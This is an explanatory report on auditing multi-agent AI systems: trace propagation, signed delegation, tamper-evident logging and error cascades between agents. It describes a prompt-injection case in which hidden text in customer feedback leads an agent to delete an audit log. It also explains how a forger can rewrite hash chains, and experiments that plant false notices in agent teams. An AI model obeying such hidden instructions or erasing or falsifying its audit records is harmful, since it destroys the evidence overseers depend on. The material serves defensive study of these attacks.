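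A span can also need more than one parent. Suppose the payment agent pays only when it has both the supplier's confirmation and a budget release from the accounts department. The payment span can have only one parent, so the tree shows one of these conditions and omits the other. Nian and colleagues say that when several agents jointly produce an outcome, an auditor has to recover part of a network instead of a single chain.

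OpenTelemetry lets developers add extra links from one span to others, including spans in other traces. In ordinary software, developers can often tell which links to add because the code names the data it uses. This is harder with a language model, because everything in its context window could have influenced its output. If the window held 30 items, a complete record would need 30 links, of which perhaps two matter. The links still narrow the search by ruling out everything the agent never received, and developers can then rerun the agent with altered inputs to test the most likely causes.

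### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

Even when two companies pass identifiers to each other correctly, they can fail to understand each other's spans if they use different names. If one calls a step "tool_call" and the other calls it "function_run", a search for either name finds only one company's steps. OpenTelemetry addresses this with semantic conventions that define common names for span types and their fields. According to *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), the conventions represent each agent invocation, model call and tool call as a span, and token use and duration as metrics.

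In 2025, OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* reported a draft convention for individual agents, based on a Google white paper, and discussions about a common convention for the frameworks developers use to build them, such as CrewAI, AutoGen and LangGraph. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists later changes. Version 1.39 added conventions for tool connections through the Model Context Protocol. Version 1.40 added a span for retrieval, which gives each document fetch its own record. Version 1.41 split the agent-invocation span into one kind for calls to remote agents and another for agents that run inside the same program, which helps show where a trace passes from one program to another.

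The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions had "Development" status in May 2026, with no public date for a stable version. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June so that they could change on their own schedule, and that repository still had no official release as of 21 August.

Changes to field names can break monitoring. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. A retailer's alert that searches for the old name would stop firing for any agent that had switched to the new one. There are also rival vocabularies. *AgentTrace* (2026) presents its own format as the first open standard for structured agent logging, though OpenTelemetry's draft dates from the year before.

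Only the vocabulary of the agent conventions is still unstable. The trace identifier, the parent entry and the W3C header have been settled for years and work the same for an agent as for a web shop, so a company doesn't need to wait for the agent conventions to mature before passing identifiers along.

### What agent software records in practice

Other work supports Partnership on AI's finding that agent frameworks keep inconsistent records. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the tool-call logs of existing frameworks are too inconsistent and too poorly suited to auditing for anyone to attribute a run afterwards.

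Records are hard to link partly because each vendor began with its own design. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) compares several. Amazon's Bedrock returns a trace with each of an agent's responses. OpenAI's software kit for agents collects spans under one workflow, with separate types for model calls, tool calls, safety checks and handoffs to another agent. Google's managed service exports traces in OpenTelemetry's format. Any of these may be enough for a developer who stays with one vendor. But a chain that starts at Amazon, hands over to an OpenAI agent and ends at Google leaves three sets of records that someone has to translate into a common format.

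A framework can send valid OpenTelemetry data in which the links between spans are missing or wrong, leaving the spans without a reliable structure. Pydantic, which sells a tracing product, warns in its documentation that its specialised views of agents depend on the parent-child relationships a framework emits.

Some platforms offer much less. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) examined Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents for developers. To find out what an agent had done, a developer had to request the log repeatedly and scan the text for messages. The platform offered no tracing across agents, and the log kept only recent events, with no searchable history. If the olive oil order had passed through an agent on such a platform, the record of it might have been deleted before the oil arrived.

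Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey in which only 47% of 165 people who build AI agents said they could easily trace a failure from end to end. The blind spot they named most often, at 62%, was agent behaviour, including what happens between agents. Monte Carlo sells observability software and has an interest in publishing such numbers, so they are only weak evidence of how common these problems are. Microsoft (2026), another interested party, said in November that organisations often cannot reconstruct what happened between a request and an outcome. It announced that it would develop open standards with more than 40 organisations, including Mastercard and KPMG.

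### Where the links break

Links between records can be missing even within a single system. The monitoring assistant in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* consists of five agents, all from one team and all using OpenTelemetry. Each agent writes its own log, so following a request across them means joining the logs afterwards. The paper notes that including the trace identifier in messages between agents would remove the need for this. If a team that works on observability has left that step for later, a grocer's software supplier probably has too.

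The link between records can also break at tool servers. An agent that uses the Model Context Protocol often starts a tool server on the same computer and communicates with it through plain text streams, which have no web headers to carry the `traceparent` line. The developer has to put the line inside the message itself, and the tool server has to be programmed to read it there. A server that doesn't read it will still carry out the call correctly, so nobody has a reason to notice the missing link until an investigation.

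Broken links are harder to notice when agents share memory. Suppose the note "olive oil comes in single bottles" was saved to the agent's memory in March, and the agent read it while placing an order in October. The trace of the October order can show that the agent read the note, but the note was written during another job, under another trace identifier, and perhaps by another agent. Unless the note carries the identifier of the span that created it, the retailer can't trace it to its source. The attack survey's proposed log format includes links between memory entries across sessions, which would close this gap. The links would also let the retailer list every order that any agent placed after reading the bad note.

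Third-party services cause the same break described above with the supplier, and can also hide how many parties took part. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent delegates a task to a second agent, which picks a third-party add-on that calls an outside service. The log shows the second agent's call to the service, but not which agent began the task or that the add-on was chosen at runtime, so investigators focus on the wrong party throughout.

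Records can also lose their link when a person carries information from one system to another. Suppose a shop manager reads "240 cases" in the agent's chat window and types it into the supplier's web form. The supplier's system correctly records that a human placed the order, but it has no record of the agent's involvement. Headers are lost when a person copies the information, but a visible reference can be kept if the agent prints a short code, such as "ref. 7K2-114", beside the quantity and the form has a field for it. Some people will leave the field empty, but this remedy is inexpensive and is the only one here that works without changing the software between the two companies.

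### Agent identifiers and signed delegation

A complete trace connects the truck to the restocking job, but it doesn't show who was responsible for the job or whether the agent that claimed to act for the retailer was authorised to do so.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) proposed agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. With an identifier, the other party would know that it is dealing with an AI agent, and which one. Later that year, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea for individual instances of a system. "Purchasing agent 4.2" may describe 3,000 copies at 3,000 shops, so a supplier investigating an order needs to know which copy sent it, to query that copy and to block it without cutting off the others.

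An identifier alone is as easy to fake as a trace header. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes extending the login standards that websites already use. The agent would carry a digitally signed token that names the user and the agent and states what the user allows the agent to do. Producing the signature requires a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

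With such a token, the supplier's software could read that the purchasing agent may spend up to $5,000 per order and reject the $23,040 order. The delegation record would then have prevented the failure as well as documented it. The agent could still place five orders of $4,608 each, and all of them would pass. But if all five carry the identifier of the same delegation, the supplier can link them and add them up.

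Companies have started to build parts of this. In 2025, Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own entries in a company's account directory. The same year, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a signed "mandate" records what a user has authorised an agent to buy. These efforts are easier within one company or payment system than across a chain of unrelated parties. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that many organisations cannot reliably trace an agent's actions back to a human sponsor. It recommends linking every meaningful action to the agent's identity, the person or system that initiated it, the authorisation in force at the time, and the environment and policies under which the agent ran.

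Nian and colleagues observe that work on authenticated delegation deals with who may act, while tracing who caused an outcome through a chain of agents is largely unsolved. The payment agent was authorised to pay for the olive oil. Its token would be valid, and the payment would be within its limits if the manager had set them high enough, but the signature would not show that a catalogue line had been misread two steps earlier. An investigator needs both the delegation chain and the trace, linked by writing the delegation's identifier into the trace's spans.

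People affected by an agent's action may need more than a record of it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the authority, the policy, the change that mattered and the responsible actor to a procedure for questioning the action and altering its consequences. For example, a supplier left with 240 returned cases could receive every span and signature but still have nobody to send those records to.

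## Keeping records that cannot be altered unnoticed

Suppose the retailer in the olive oil order rents its purchasing agent from a software firm, and their contract makes the firm liable for any large order the agent places without approval. The approval field in the order's record holds "none requested", so the firm would have to pay the $23,040. The firm's own staff run the database and could change the field to "approved by shop manager" so that the firm avoids paying.

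An intruder may alter a log to hide a break-in or make someone else look responsible, but an agent can damage one without any motive. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. An instruction hidden in the feedback leads the model to issue a database command that lists the users and then deletes a table called `audit_log`. If the agent's account has permission to delete tables, the command destroys the log.

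Few published designs guard against unnoticed changes to records. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed. A record is tamper-evident if someone can detect later changes to it, even if nothing prevented them.

### From append-only storage to a hash chain

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones. It would have stopped the agent's delete command. But its security depends on the device working correctly, as Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* points out about write-only hardware. An administrator who can swap the disk for an edited copy can bypass the protection, and nothing in the entries will reveal the swap.

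A hash chain makes such a change visible. Each entry stores the fingerprint of the entry before it, and its own fingerprint covers both its content and that stored value:

hᵢ = H(contentᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into 64 hexadecimal digits, called a hash. Changing one letter of the text gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping.

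Here are four entries from the morning of the order, with invented fingerprints shortened to four digits.

| Entry | Content | Stored fingerprint of previous entry | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catalogue lookup: "case of 12" | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Approval: none requested | 7c1e | 3a90 |
| 3 | Order: 240 cases, $23,040 | 3a90 | e52b |
| 4 | Supplier's reply: confirmed | e52b | 18d4 |

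An employee changes entry 2 to "approved by shop manager", and an auditor later recomputes the chain from the start. Entry 1 still gives 7c1e, which matches the value stored in entry 2. Entry 2 now gives b6f7, but entry 3 holds 3a90, so the check fails at the link between them. The link between entries 3 and 4 still passes, so entry 2 is the one that was changed. The auditor can also test a guess at the old wording. If entry 2 gives 3a90 with "none requested" in it, that was the original.

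A more careful forger would also put b6f7 into entry 3. That changes the fingerprint of entry 3, so the forger also has to correct entry 4, the last in the chain. Every link then passes the check. The only difference is that the last fingerprint is 5d31 instead of 18d4, and nobody will notice unless someone out of the forger's reach wrote down 18d4. A longer chain is hardly more work, because a computer can recompute 100,000 entries in seconds.

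The end of a chain is easy to tamper with, even for a careless forger, because no later entry holds the last entry's fingerprint. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of a signed chain. The check detected forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, timestamp, tool or arguments. It did not detect when entries were deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

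### Proving one entry without showing the rest

The software firm may serve thousands of shops and keep one log for all of them. To connect the approval entry to the latest fingerprint in a chain, the retailer would need every entry in between. A Merkle tree shortens this. Software fingerprints each entry, then fingerprints the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats until a single value, the root, remains:

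```
            root
          /      \
       F12        F34
      /   \      /   \
    F1     F2  F3     F4
```

To prove that the approval entry is in the log, the firm sends the retailer that entry plus F1 and F34. The retailer fingerprints the entry to get F2, combines F1 and F2 into F12, combines F12 with F34, and compares the result with the root it already holds. This check, called an inclusion proof, fails if anyone has changed even one letter of the entry.

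The proof grows by about one fingerprint each time the log doubles, so 100 entries need seven fingerprints and a million need 20. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that 3 kilobytes of proof are enough for a log of 80 million events. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains a second kind of proof, called a consistency proof. It lets someone who saved yesterday's root check that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, with new ones only at the end.

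The tree needs only fingerprints of the entries, so the firm can encrypt the entries and disclose them one at a time. In the recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, every event has its own encryption key. The software derives that key from a key for the event's batch, and it derives the batch key from a master secret. An auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't work out the others. The tool name and time of each event stay readable without a key.

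This protects the other shops only while the firm cooperates with the audit. If a court compels the firm to surrender a batch key, the recipient can read the whole batch. The firm can make old records permanently unreadable without breaking the chain, but it must destroy the batch's key material, or it could derive the records' keys again. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this satisfies European privacy law.

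### Why signatures are not enough

Aegis links its entries in a hash chain and signs each one with the agent's secret key, so nobody without the key can forge an entry. That puts it at the top of the four-level scale that Nian and colleagues use for evidence integrity, above append-only and hash-chained records.

The top level still doesn't settle the dispute over the olive oil, because the firm holds the key and can sign the altered entry as easily as the original. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes a similar point about append-only logs, which still require outsiders to trust the operator if the operator runs its own log. Signing late doesn't help either because, as Nian and colleagues note, a signature added on Friday doesn't show that the entry stayed the same between Monday and Friday.

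An intruder who takes over the machine may find the key there. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect the entries written before the break-in that takes little computation. After each entry, the machine replaces its key with a fingerprint of that key and erases the old one, while a trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key. An intruder who breaks in at 9:10 finds only the current key and can't use it to recover the key that protected the order at 9:00.

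The records are protected from tampering by the firm itself only if someone else holds a copy of the root. Otherwise, according to transparency.dev, an operator could recalculate the whole tree around an altered record and nobody could detect it. If the firm sends the retailer a short message with a signed root every hour, changing the 9:00 entry later produces a root that conflicts with the retailer's copy. The firm can't deny sending that copy because its signature is on it.

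A dishonest firm could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the retailer and the other to the supplier. Each version would pass every internal check. To detect this, the retailer and the supplier would have to compare the roots they were given, or insist that the firm post a single root where both can see it, which engineers call anchoring.

### Tests of the layers and their cost

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers by adding them one at a time. They generated artificial runs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tool calls in eight categories, such as file access, database queries and approvals, with about 15% of the calls running concurrently. The recorder builds a Merkle tree over every 100 events and anchors a value that also covers the previous batch:

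Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, so deleting a whole batch breaks the sequence. The researchers then tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions, including the last two entries, and counted how often a verifier detected the changes.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Plus Merkle trees | Plus anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
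| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the final entry, and there were no false alarms. The perfect scores follow from the mathematics as long as the verifier has genuine roots to compare with, so the test mainly confirms that the program works. The careful forger of the olive oil record belongs in the last row, because recomputing all later entries creates a second, internally consistent version.

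Recording an event with full protection took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the structured fields and the protection together roughly doubled the time and storage needed. The event that closes a batch took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the software then signs a blockchain transaction. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a design that works inside the operating system's kernel, reports 0.73 microseconds for a hash-chained audit record.

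Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum directly and $2.30 on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions cheaply and settles them on Ethereum. They measured the computation for 100 transactions on a test network but assumed the prices.

An entry can be altered unnoticed until its batch is anchored. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves a window of 100 seconds. Batches of ten cut the window to ten seconds and cost $22.95 per 100,000 events. The window is much longer when events are rare. If the retailer had its own log, with 31 orders a month and four recorded actions per order, a batch of 100 would take more than three weeks to fill. Closing the batch every hour instead would cost about $20 a year at the same prices.

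Nian and colleagues cite a delay of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis. Yuan and colleagues measured it over 1,000 consecutive tool calls on a local installation, and it covers the whole detour through the gateway: extracting the text from the call, the network round trip, scanning for risks and checking policies. One call in 20 took longer than 14.7 milliseconds. The fingerprints probably account for very little of the delay. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports that all checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, mostly for verifying signatures, but it includes no measurements with thousands of agents running. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to reply, so these delays are a poor reason to leave an agent's log unprotected.

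### Where to lodge the root

The options differ mainly in whom an outsider has to trust.

| Option | What it provides | Whom or what outsiders must trust | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Old entries that the device refuses to change | The operator and its device | Internal audits |
| Timestamping service | A signed statement that a fingerprint existed at a given time | The service | Two parties that agreed on the service beforehand |
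| Transparency log | An append-only Merkle tree that outsiders can check | The log's operator, subject to those checks | Parties that already share a log |
| Public blockchain | A lasting public copy of the root | That the chain keeps running and its history stays fixed | Disputes between parties with no agreed intermediary |

Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain for disputes between organisations, but they accept that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. They did not test their system against either. Most trade between companies meets that condition. The retailer, its supplier and the software firm sign contracts with one another, and a contract can name a timestamping service. *NovaFabric* combines signatures with a trusted timestamp and a separate Merkle log for each customer, without a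 blockchain.

A blockchain makes more sense for agents that deal with strangers, but the parties still need to know beforehand which blockchain account belongs to the operator. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could anchor two histories under two accounts and later pick the one it prefers. The blockchain holds only the root, so if the operator loses the log entries, the root proves that a log existed but not what it contained.

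### When the log is missing

Sometimes no log survives and an auditor has only the text the agents wrote, perhaps pasted into an email. Nian and colleagues cite experiments by some of the same researchers as evidence that an auditor can still recover part of what happened. In those experiments, reported in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), each agent had a secret key that slightly altered its choice of word fragments as it wrote. An auditor who holds all the keys slides a window along the finished text, scores each stretch against every key, and marks a change of author where the scores shift.

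They first tested the method on conversations among four to six agents arranged as a star, a chain or a tree. It assigned 82% to 87% of the fragments to the right agent, while two language models given only the text each assigned less than 33% correctly. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to the task, assigned 74% to 84% correctly, so the new method improves on them only modestly.

A second experiment used transcripts of failed tasks in which people had labelled which agent was responsible. With the agents' names intact, three diagnosis methods picked the right agent 35% to 54% of the time. Removing the names cut this to between 0% and 4%, and the hidden signal raised it to between 22% and 24%. The auditor would still blame the wrong agent about three times in four.

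Every agent has to mark its text in advance, heavy rewriting erodes the signal, and the experiments did not cover deliberate forgery. The method would be little help with the olive oil order, because an order is a few words and numbers, probably too short to carry a statistical signal, and its text doesn't show whether anyone approved it.

### False, missing and unread entries

A valid chain with an outside root shows that nobody has changed the entries since the root was lodged, but the entries may have been false from the start. If the firm's software falsely recorded "approved by shop manager" at 9:00, the chain would preserve that entry like any other. An intruder in full control of the machine can also write false entries, and Bindschaedler and colleagues follow Schneier and Kelsey in guaranteeing nothing about entries written after the intruder takes control. The chain also has no gap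 where an event never reached the recorder, so the retailer still needs to compare its log with the supplier's monthly statement.

Someone also has to check the log. In Crosby and Wallach's design, auditors check an untrusted log for tampering by repeatedly demanding proof that it still contains old events. Reading the entries is a separate job, and people can neglect it even when the log is public and works perfectly.

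In web security, for example, certificate authorities issue the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity, and Certificate Transparency publishes these certificates in Merkle-tree logs that anyone can search. Between February 2024 and August 2025, an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for a public service, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina had published them in the logs as standard procedure, according to a spokesperson quoted in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*.

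*Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Cloudflare learned of the twelve certificates from outsiders around the start of September 2025 and found no evidence that attackers had used them. Red Hot Cyber quotes the company's admission that "we failed three times". One failure was that Cloudflare's alerts did not cover certificates issued for an IP address, so the first of the twelve went unnoticed for about a year and a half.

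## How a local failure spreads through connected systems

While nobody reads a log, other systems keep acting on the mistakes it records. The confirmation, payment and truck for the olive oil went wrong only because the order was wrong, which makes this a cascading failure.

### Cascades, coincidences and shared causes

Several failures can happen on one morning without being a cascade. If the shop's card reader also breaks and a driver gets lost, the retailer has three independent problems, and cancelling the olive oil solves only one.

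Failures with a shared cause can look like a cascade. Suppose 3,000 shops rent the same purchasing agent, and their supplier changes the unit in its catalogue overnight from "bottle" to "case of 12". By ten o'clock, hundreds of shops have ordered twelve times what they needed. These errors all come from the catalogue change, and no shop's order caused another's, even though the mistake seems to be spreading.

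Shared causes also make simultaneous failures far more likely. Suppose five agents each misread the line once in 100 attempts. If their mistakes are independent, all five misread it together once in ten billion attempts. If they run on the same model and whether it errs depends only on the wording, all five misread it together once in 100 attempts. The rate for real agents is probably somewhere in between.

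An investigator has to search for the two patterns differently. In a cascade, the investigator can follow parent links from the truck back to the order. A shared cause leaves hundreds of separate traces with no links between them, so someone has to notice that they all contain the same catalogue text or model version. Withdrawing one order early enough stops one cascade, but a shared cause can start hundreds at once, and the software firm would have to pause the agent everywhere.

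In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared errors that reach every agent with errors that reach only one. They had teams of agents answer questions that require facts from several documents. Each team worked together in one of six ways, such as voting, debating or passing work from one agent to the next, and ran on one of three Qwen models. The researchers planted an error in either the agents' shared input or a single agent's input. The shared error lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the single-agent error lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points.

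This is a reason to worry about the catalogue line that every shop reads. But the agents shared an input, and no team mixed models for comparison, so we can't tell from it how dangerous it is for everyone to use the same model.

### Routes from one system to the next

A failure spreads most directly through text that one agent writes and another reuses. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. The second condition covers the truck booking, which might say only "one large truck, Thursday". A search for "240 cases" would miss it, even though the booking depends on that figure.

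Shared memory lets one mistake reach many agents, including some that join much later. In AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents, every agent reads the whole group conversation. In MetaGPT, where agents play different roles in a software company, agents in later roles read several earlier documents as well as the one from their immediate predecessor. Correcting the agent that wrote a false note does not correct the agents that have already read it.

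Tool calls have side effects that remain after the agent gives up or changes course. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that sends a user's address to a restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another, leaving the address with the first. They also warn that if a user withdraws consent halfway through a task, another agent may carry on as if the consent still held. Likewise, the retailer can cancel the olive oil order, but the truck will still come unless the cancellation reaches the scheduling agent.

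Retries can spread a failure without passing on any false information. Suppose the supplier's order system can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. If it stalls briefly and every agent that gets no answer tries again up to three times, the load can climb towards 320 requests a second. The system can't answer that many in time, so the agents keep retrying after the original fault has gone. Retries at several layers multiply. If the agent, its gateway and the supplier's web server each make up to four attempts, one order can become 64 requests to the database. Engineers therefore cap the number of retries and make programs wait longer, and for random lengths of time, between attempts.

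Traces are a poor guide to overload caused by retries. When a shop's order fails because other shops are retrying theirs, its trace has no parent link to those shops, since none of them sent it anything. The supplier has to look at its total load instead.

### When an error grows

Xie and colleagues model the spread of one false claim through a team of agents, much as epidemiologists model an infection. Time passes in rounds, and sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t. Two numbers control the spread:

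- β (beta), the spread probability, is the chance that one agent holding the claim passes it to one reader in one round.
- δ (delta), the recovery rate, is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, because it forgets the claim, corrects itself or checks a source.

The probability for the next round is:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The first part covers agents that already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers agents that picked it up from at least one colleague. The product ∏ runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads, and gives the chance that none of them passes the claim on. If β is 0.2, an agent that reads two colleagues who both hold the claim adopts it with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%.

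The formula becomes simpler while the claim is still rare. Almost every agent can still catch it, and two colleagues seldom pass it on at once, so the separate chances can simply be added. The total then changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ each round, where ρ (rho) is the spectral radius of the network. The error grows at first if this factor exceeds 1, which gives the condition:

βρ > δ

The spectral radius measures how fast messages multiply when agents keep passing them around. For example, suppose a hub agent exchanges messages in both directions with four workers. The hub sends one message to each worker, which makes four. Each worker sends its message back, so the hub holds four. The hub then forwards all four to every worker, which makes 16. The number of messages quadruples every two rounds, or doubles per round on average, so the spectral radius is 2.

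Let β be 0.2 and δ be 0.3, and suppose the hub has a 2% probability of holding the false claim and each worker has a 1% probability. After one round, the hub's probability is 2.2% (0.7 × 2% + 4 × 0.2 × 1%) and each worker's is 1.1% (0.7 × 1% + 0.2 × 2%). Every probability has grown by a factor of 1.1, which matches the condition, since 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.1. If better checking raises δ to 0.5, the factor falls to 0.9. After ten rounds, the probabilities would be about 2.6 times their original values with δ at 0.3, and about a third of their original values with δ at 0.5.

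The retailer could also cut the network from four workers to two. The spectral radius would then be 1.41 and the factor 0.98, so the error would slowly die out even with the weaker checking.

These calculations assume that each agent's attempt to pass on the claim is independent of the others. That assumption is weaker for agents built on the same model, because they may well accept the same claims.

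### The one-way chain

The condition fails on a simple and very common network. Suppose five agents are arranged in a line and each reads only the messages of the agent before it. A note from the first agent passes along the line and leaves at the end without multiplying. The spectral radius ρ is zero, so βρ is zero and can't exceed δ, however readily the agents accept one another's messages.

An error can still reach the end of such a chain. Xie and colleagues tested one such chain and estimated β at 0.92. Even if each agent had only one chance to pass the error on, the error would reach the fifth agent 72% of the time (0.92⁴). By the end of the test, an average of 92% of the agents held the error.

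The condition is about whether an error can sustain itself by going round in loops, and a chain has no loops. The olive oil case was a chain, running from order to confirmation to payment to truck, so the error only had to get through once to reach the truck.

Xie and colleagues do not discuss the chain's zero radius, and they test the condition against their defence only on a hub network and a fully connected one. They rightly call the condition a theoretical heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk, but anyone who used it to compare designs would rank the chain as the safest possible network.

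Yu and colleagues have a way around this. They treat every turn of an agent as a separate step, so a worker that answers the hub three times appears three times. No step can influence an earlier one, which removes all loops and leaves a finite number of paths from the planted error to the final answer. They estimate how strongly each step responds to errors in its input, then add up the effects along all paths:

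total effect = (1 + W + W² + … + Wᴸ) × direct effect

W contains the strength of every direct link, Wᵏ covers all paths of k links, and L is the length of the longest path. A chain has only one path from start to end, so its effect is the product of its link strengths. When runs are drawn this way, W has a spectral radius of zero for every run that ends, including the hub with four workers, so adding up paths is more useful than the spectral radius for a job of limited length, such as restocking a shop.

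Their method was good at ranking effects but much weaker at predicting their size. Across the three models, the correlation between the predicted and measured order of effects was 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a regression that related the planted error directly to the final answer. On scores from 0 to 1, the method's predictions were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, hardly better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. A retailer might be able to use it to find out which of two arrangements lets errors through more easily, but not to estimate how many orders would go wrong.

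### Six frameworks, almost complete spread

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted how many agents had repeated it after each of five rounds. They did this 20 times for each network shape. The values of ρ and βρ below follow from the shapes they describe.

| Network shape | β | δ | ρ | βρ | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with four workers | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
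| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0 to 1.73, depending on the links | 0 to 1.47 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |

A single message was least likely to pass on the codeword when every agent read every other agent's messages. But each agent could pick it up from any of four others, and nearly all the agents did.

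The close match between the fitted curves and the measurements is weak support for the model, because the researchers adjusted two numbers to match four averages per shape, which leaves little room for a bad fit. The recovery rates are close to zero partly because the test used a codeword with no meaning, so no agent had a reason to correct it.

In the main experiment, the researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source into one agent's instructions. They tested this in teams of three or four agents built with six common frameworks. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89.2% did on average. Several teams included a reviewer or a quality tester, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

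Where a notice was planted greatly affected how far it spread. In two frameworks with a hub, a notice planted in the hub reached the whole team, while one planted in a worker produced infection rates of only 15.9% and 9.7%. A company with limited time for checking should start with the agents whose output many others read.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as work builds on them. They cite an increase from 1.0 to 3.9 in the number of rounds containing the error before someone intervened, as the intervention moved from step 2 to step 6. However, a later intervention almost by definition leaves more time for the error. The idea is plausible, but they did not measure how much harder the correction became.

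### The 89% claim

The same researchers built a program that sits between the agents and checks their messages. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It lets matching claims through and sends contradictory ones back for a rewrite. Depending on the mode, it checks uncertain claims against outside evidence or passes them on with a warning.

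They report that the program's weakest operating mode prevents the error from reaching the final result in an average of 89% of runs, across three frameworks and three ways of presenting the planted claim. In the worst combination, the program protected only 58.3% of runs. The strictest mode averaged 94%, with a low of 76.7%.

The program clearly helped, because hardly any runs ended clean without it, but it also slowed the work. A usable, error-free result took 150 seconds on average in the quickest mode and 218 seconds in the strictest. When the agents only reviewed their own messages, such a result took 92 seconds on average, but just 32% of results stayed clean.

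Detecting false claims did little to stop this kind of spread unless the program could also block them. When the researchers left the checks running but removed the program's ability to hold back or return messages, 3.1% of runs ended clean, compared with 2.2% with no protection.

The program slowed the error's spread but did not meet the model's condition for stopping it, which requires βρ to be below δ. In a team with a hub and three workers, the quickest mode reduced β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents reached fell from 80% to 18%. But the team's spectral radius, ρ, is 1.73 and the fitted δ was zero, so βρ was still 0.12 above δ. The run ended before the error could spread further, but in a team that works all day, it might reach more agents.

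### Errors that shrink

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that errors usually became smaller as they passed from agent to agent. In the main experiment, which had no planted errors, two or three agents in a row wrote about one of ten topics, such as DNA or the Roman Empire, and each agent read everything the earlier ones had written. A program split the answers into claims and used reference facts and an AI judge to score how poorly supported they were, from 0 to 1. Half of the 500 runs used two agents and half used three.

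In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The later agent corrected 35.2% of them and weakened 19.4%, but left 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% worse.

Part of the improvement came from agents saying less. They deleted 11.4% of the claims and "overcorrected" another 3.8%, meaning they damaged or removed something true. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, while the error score improved. If an agent deletes a wrong quantity from an order, the error is gone, but the supplier still doesn't know how much to send.

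The choice of models probably explains another part of the fall. LLaMA-3-70B's average score is identical to the third agents' average to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's average matches the first agents' average. The main runs therefore seem to have used one fixed order, with GPT-5.3 first and LLaMA last, so the fall could partly reflect a switch to a model that scores better anyway.

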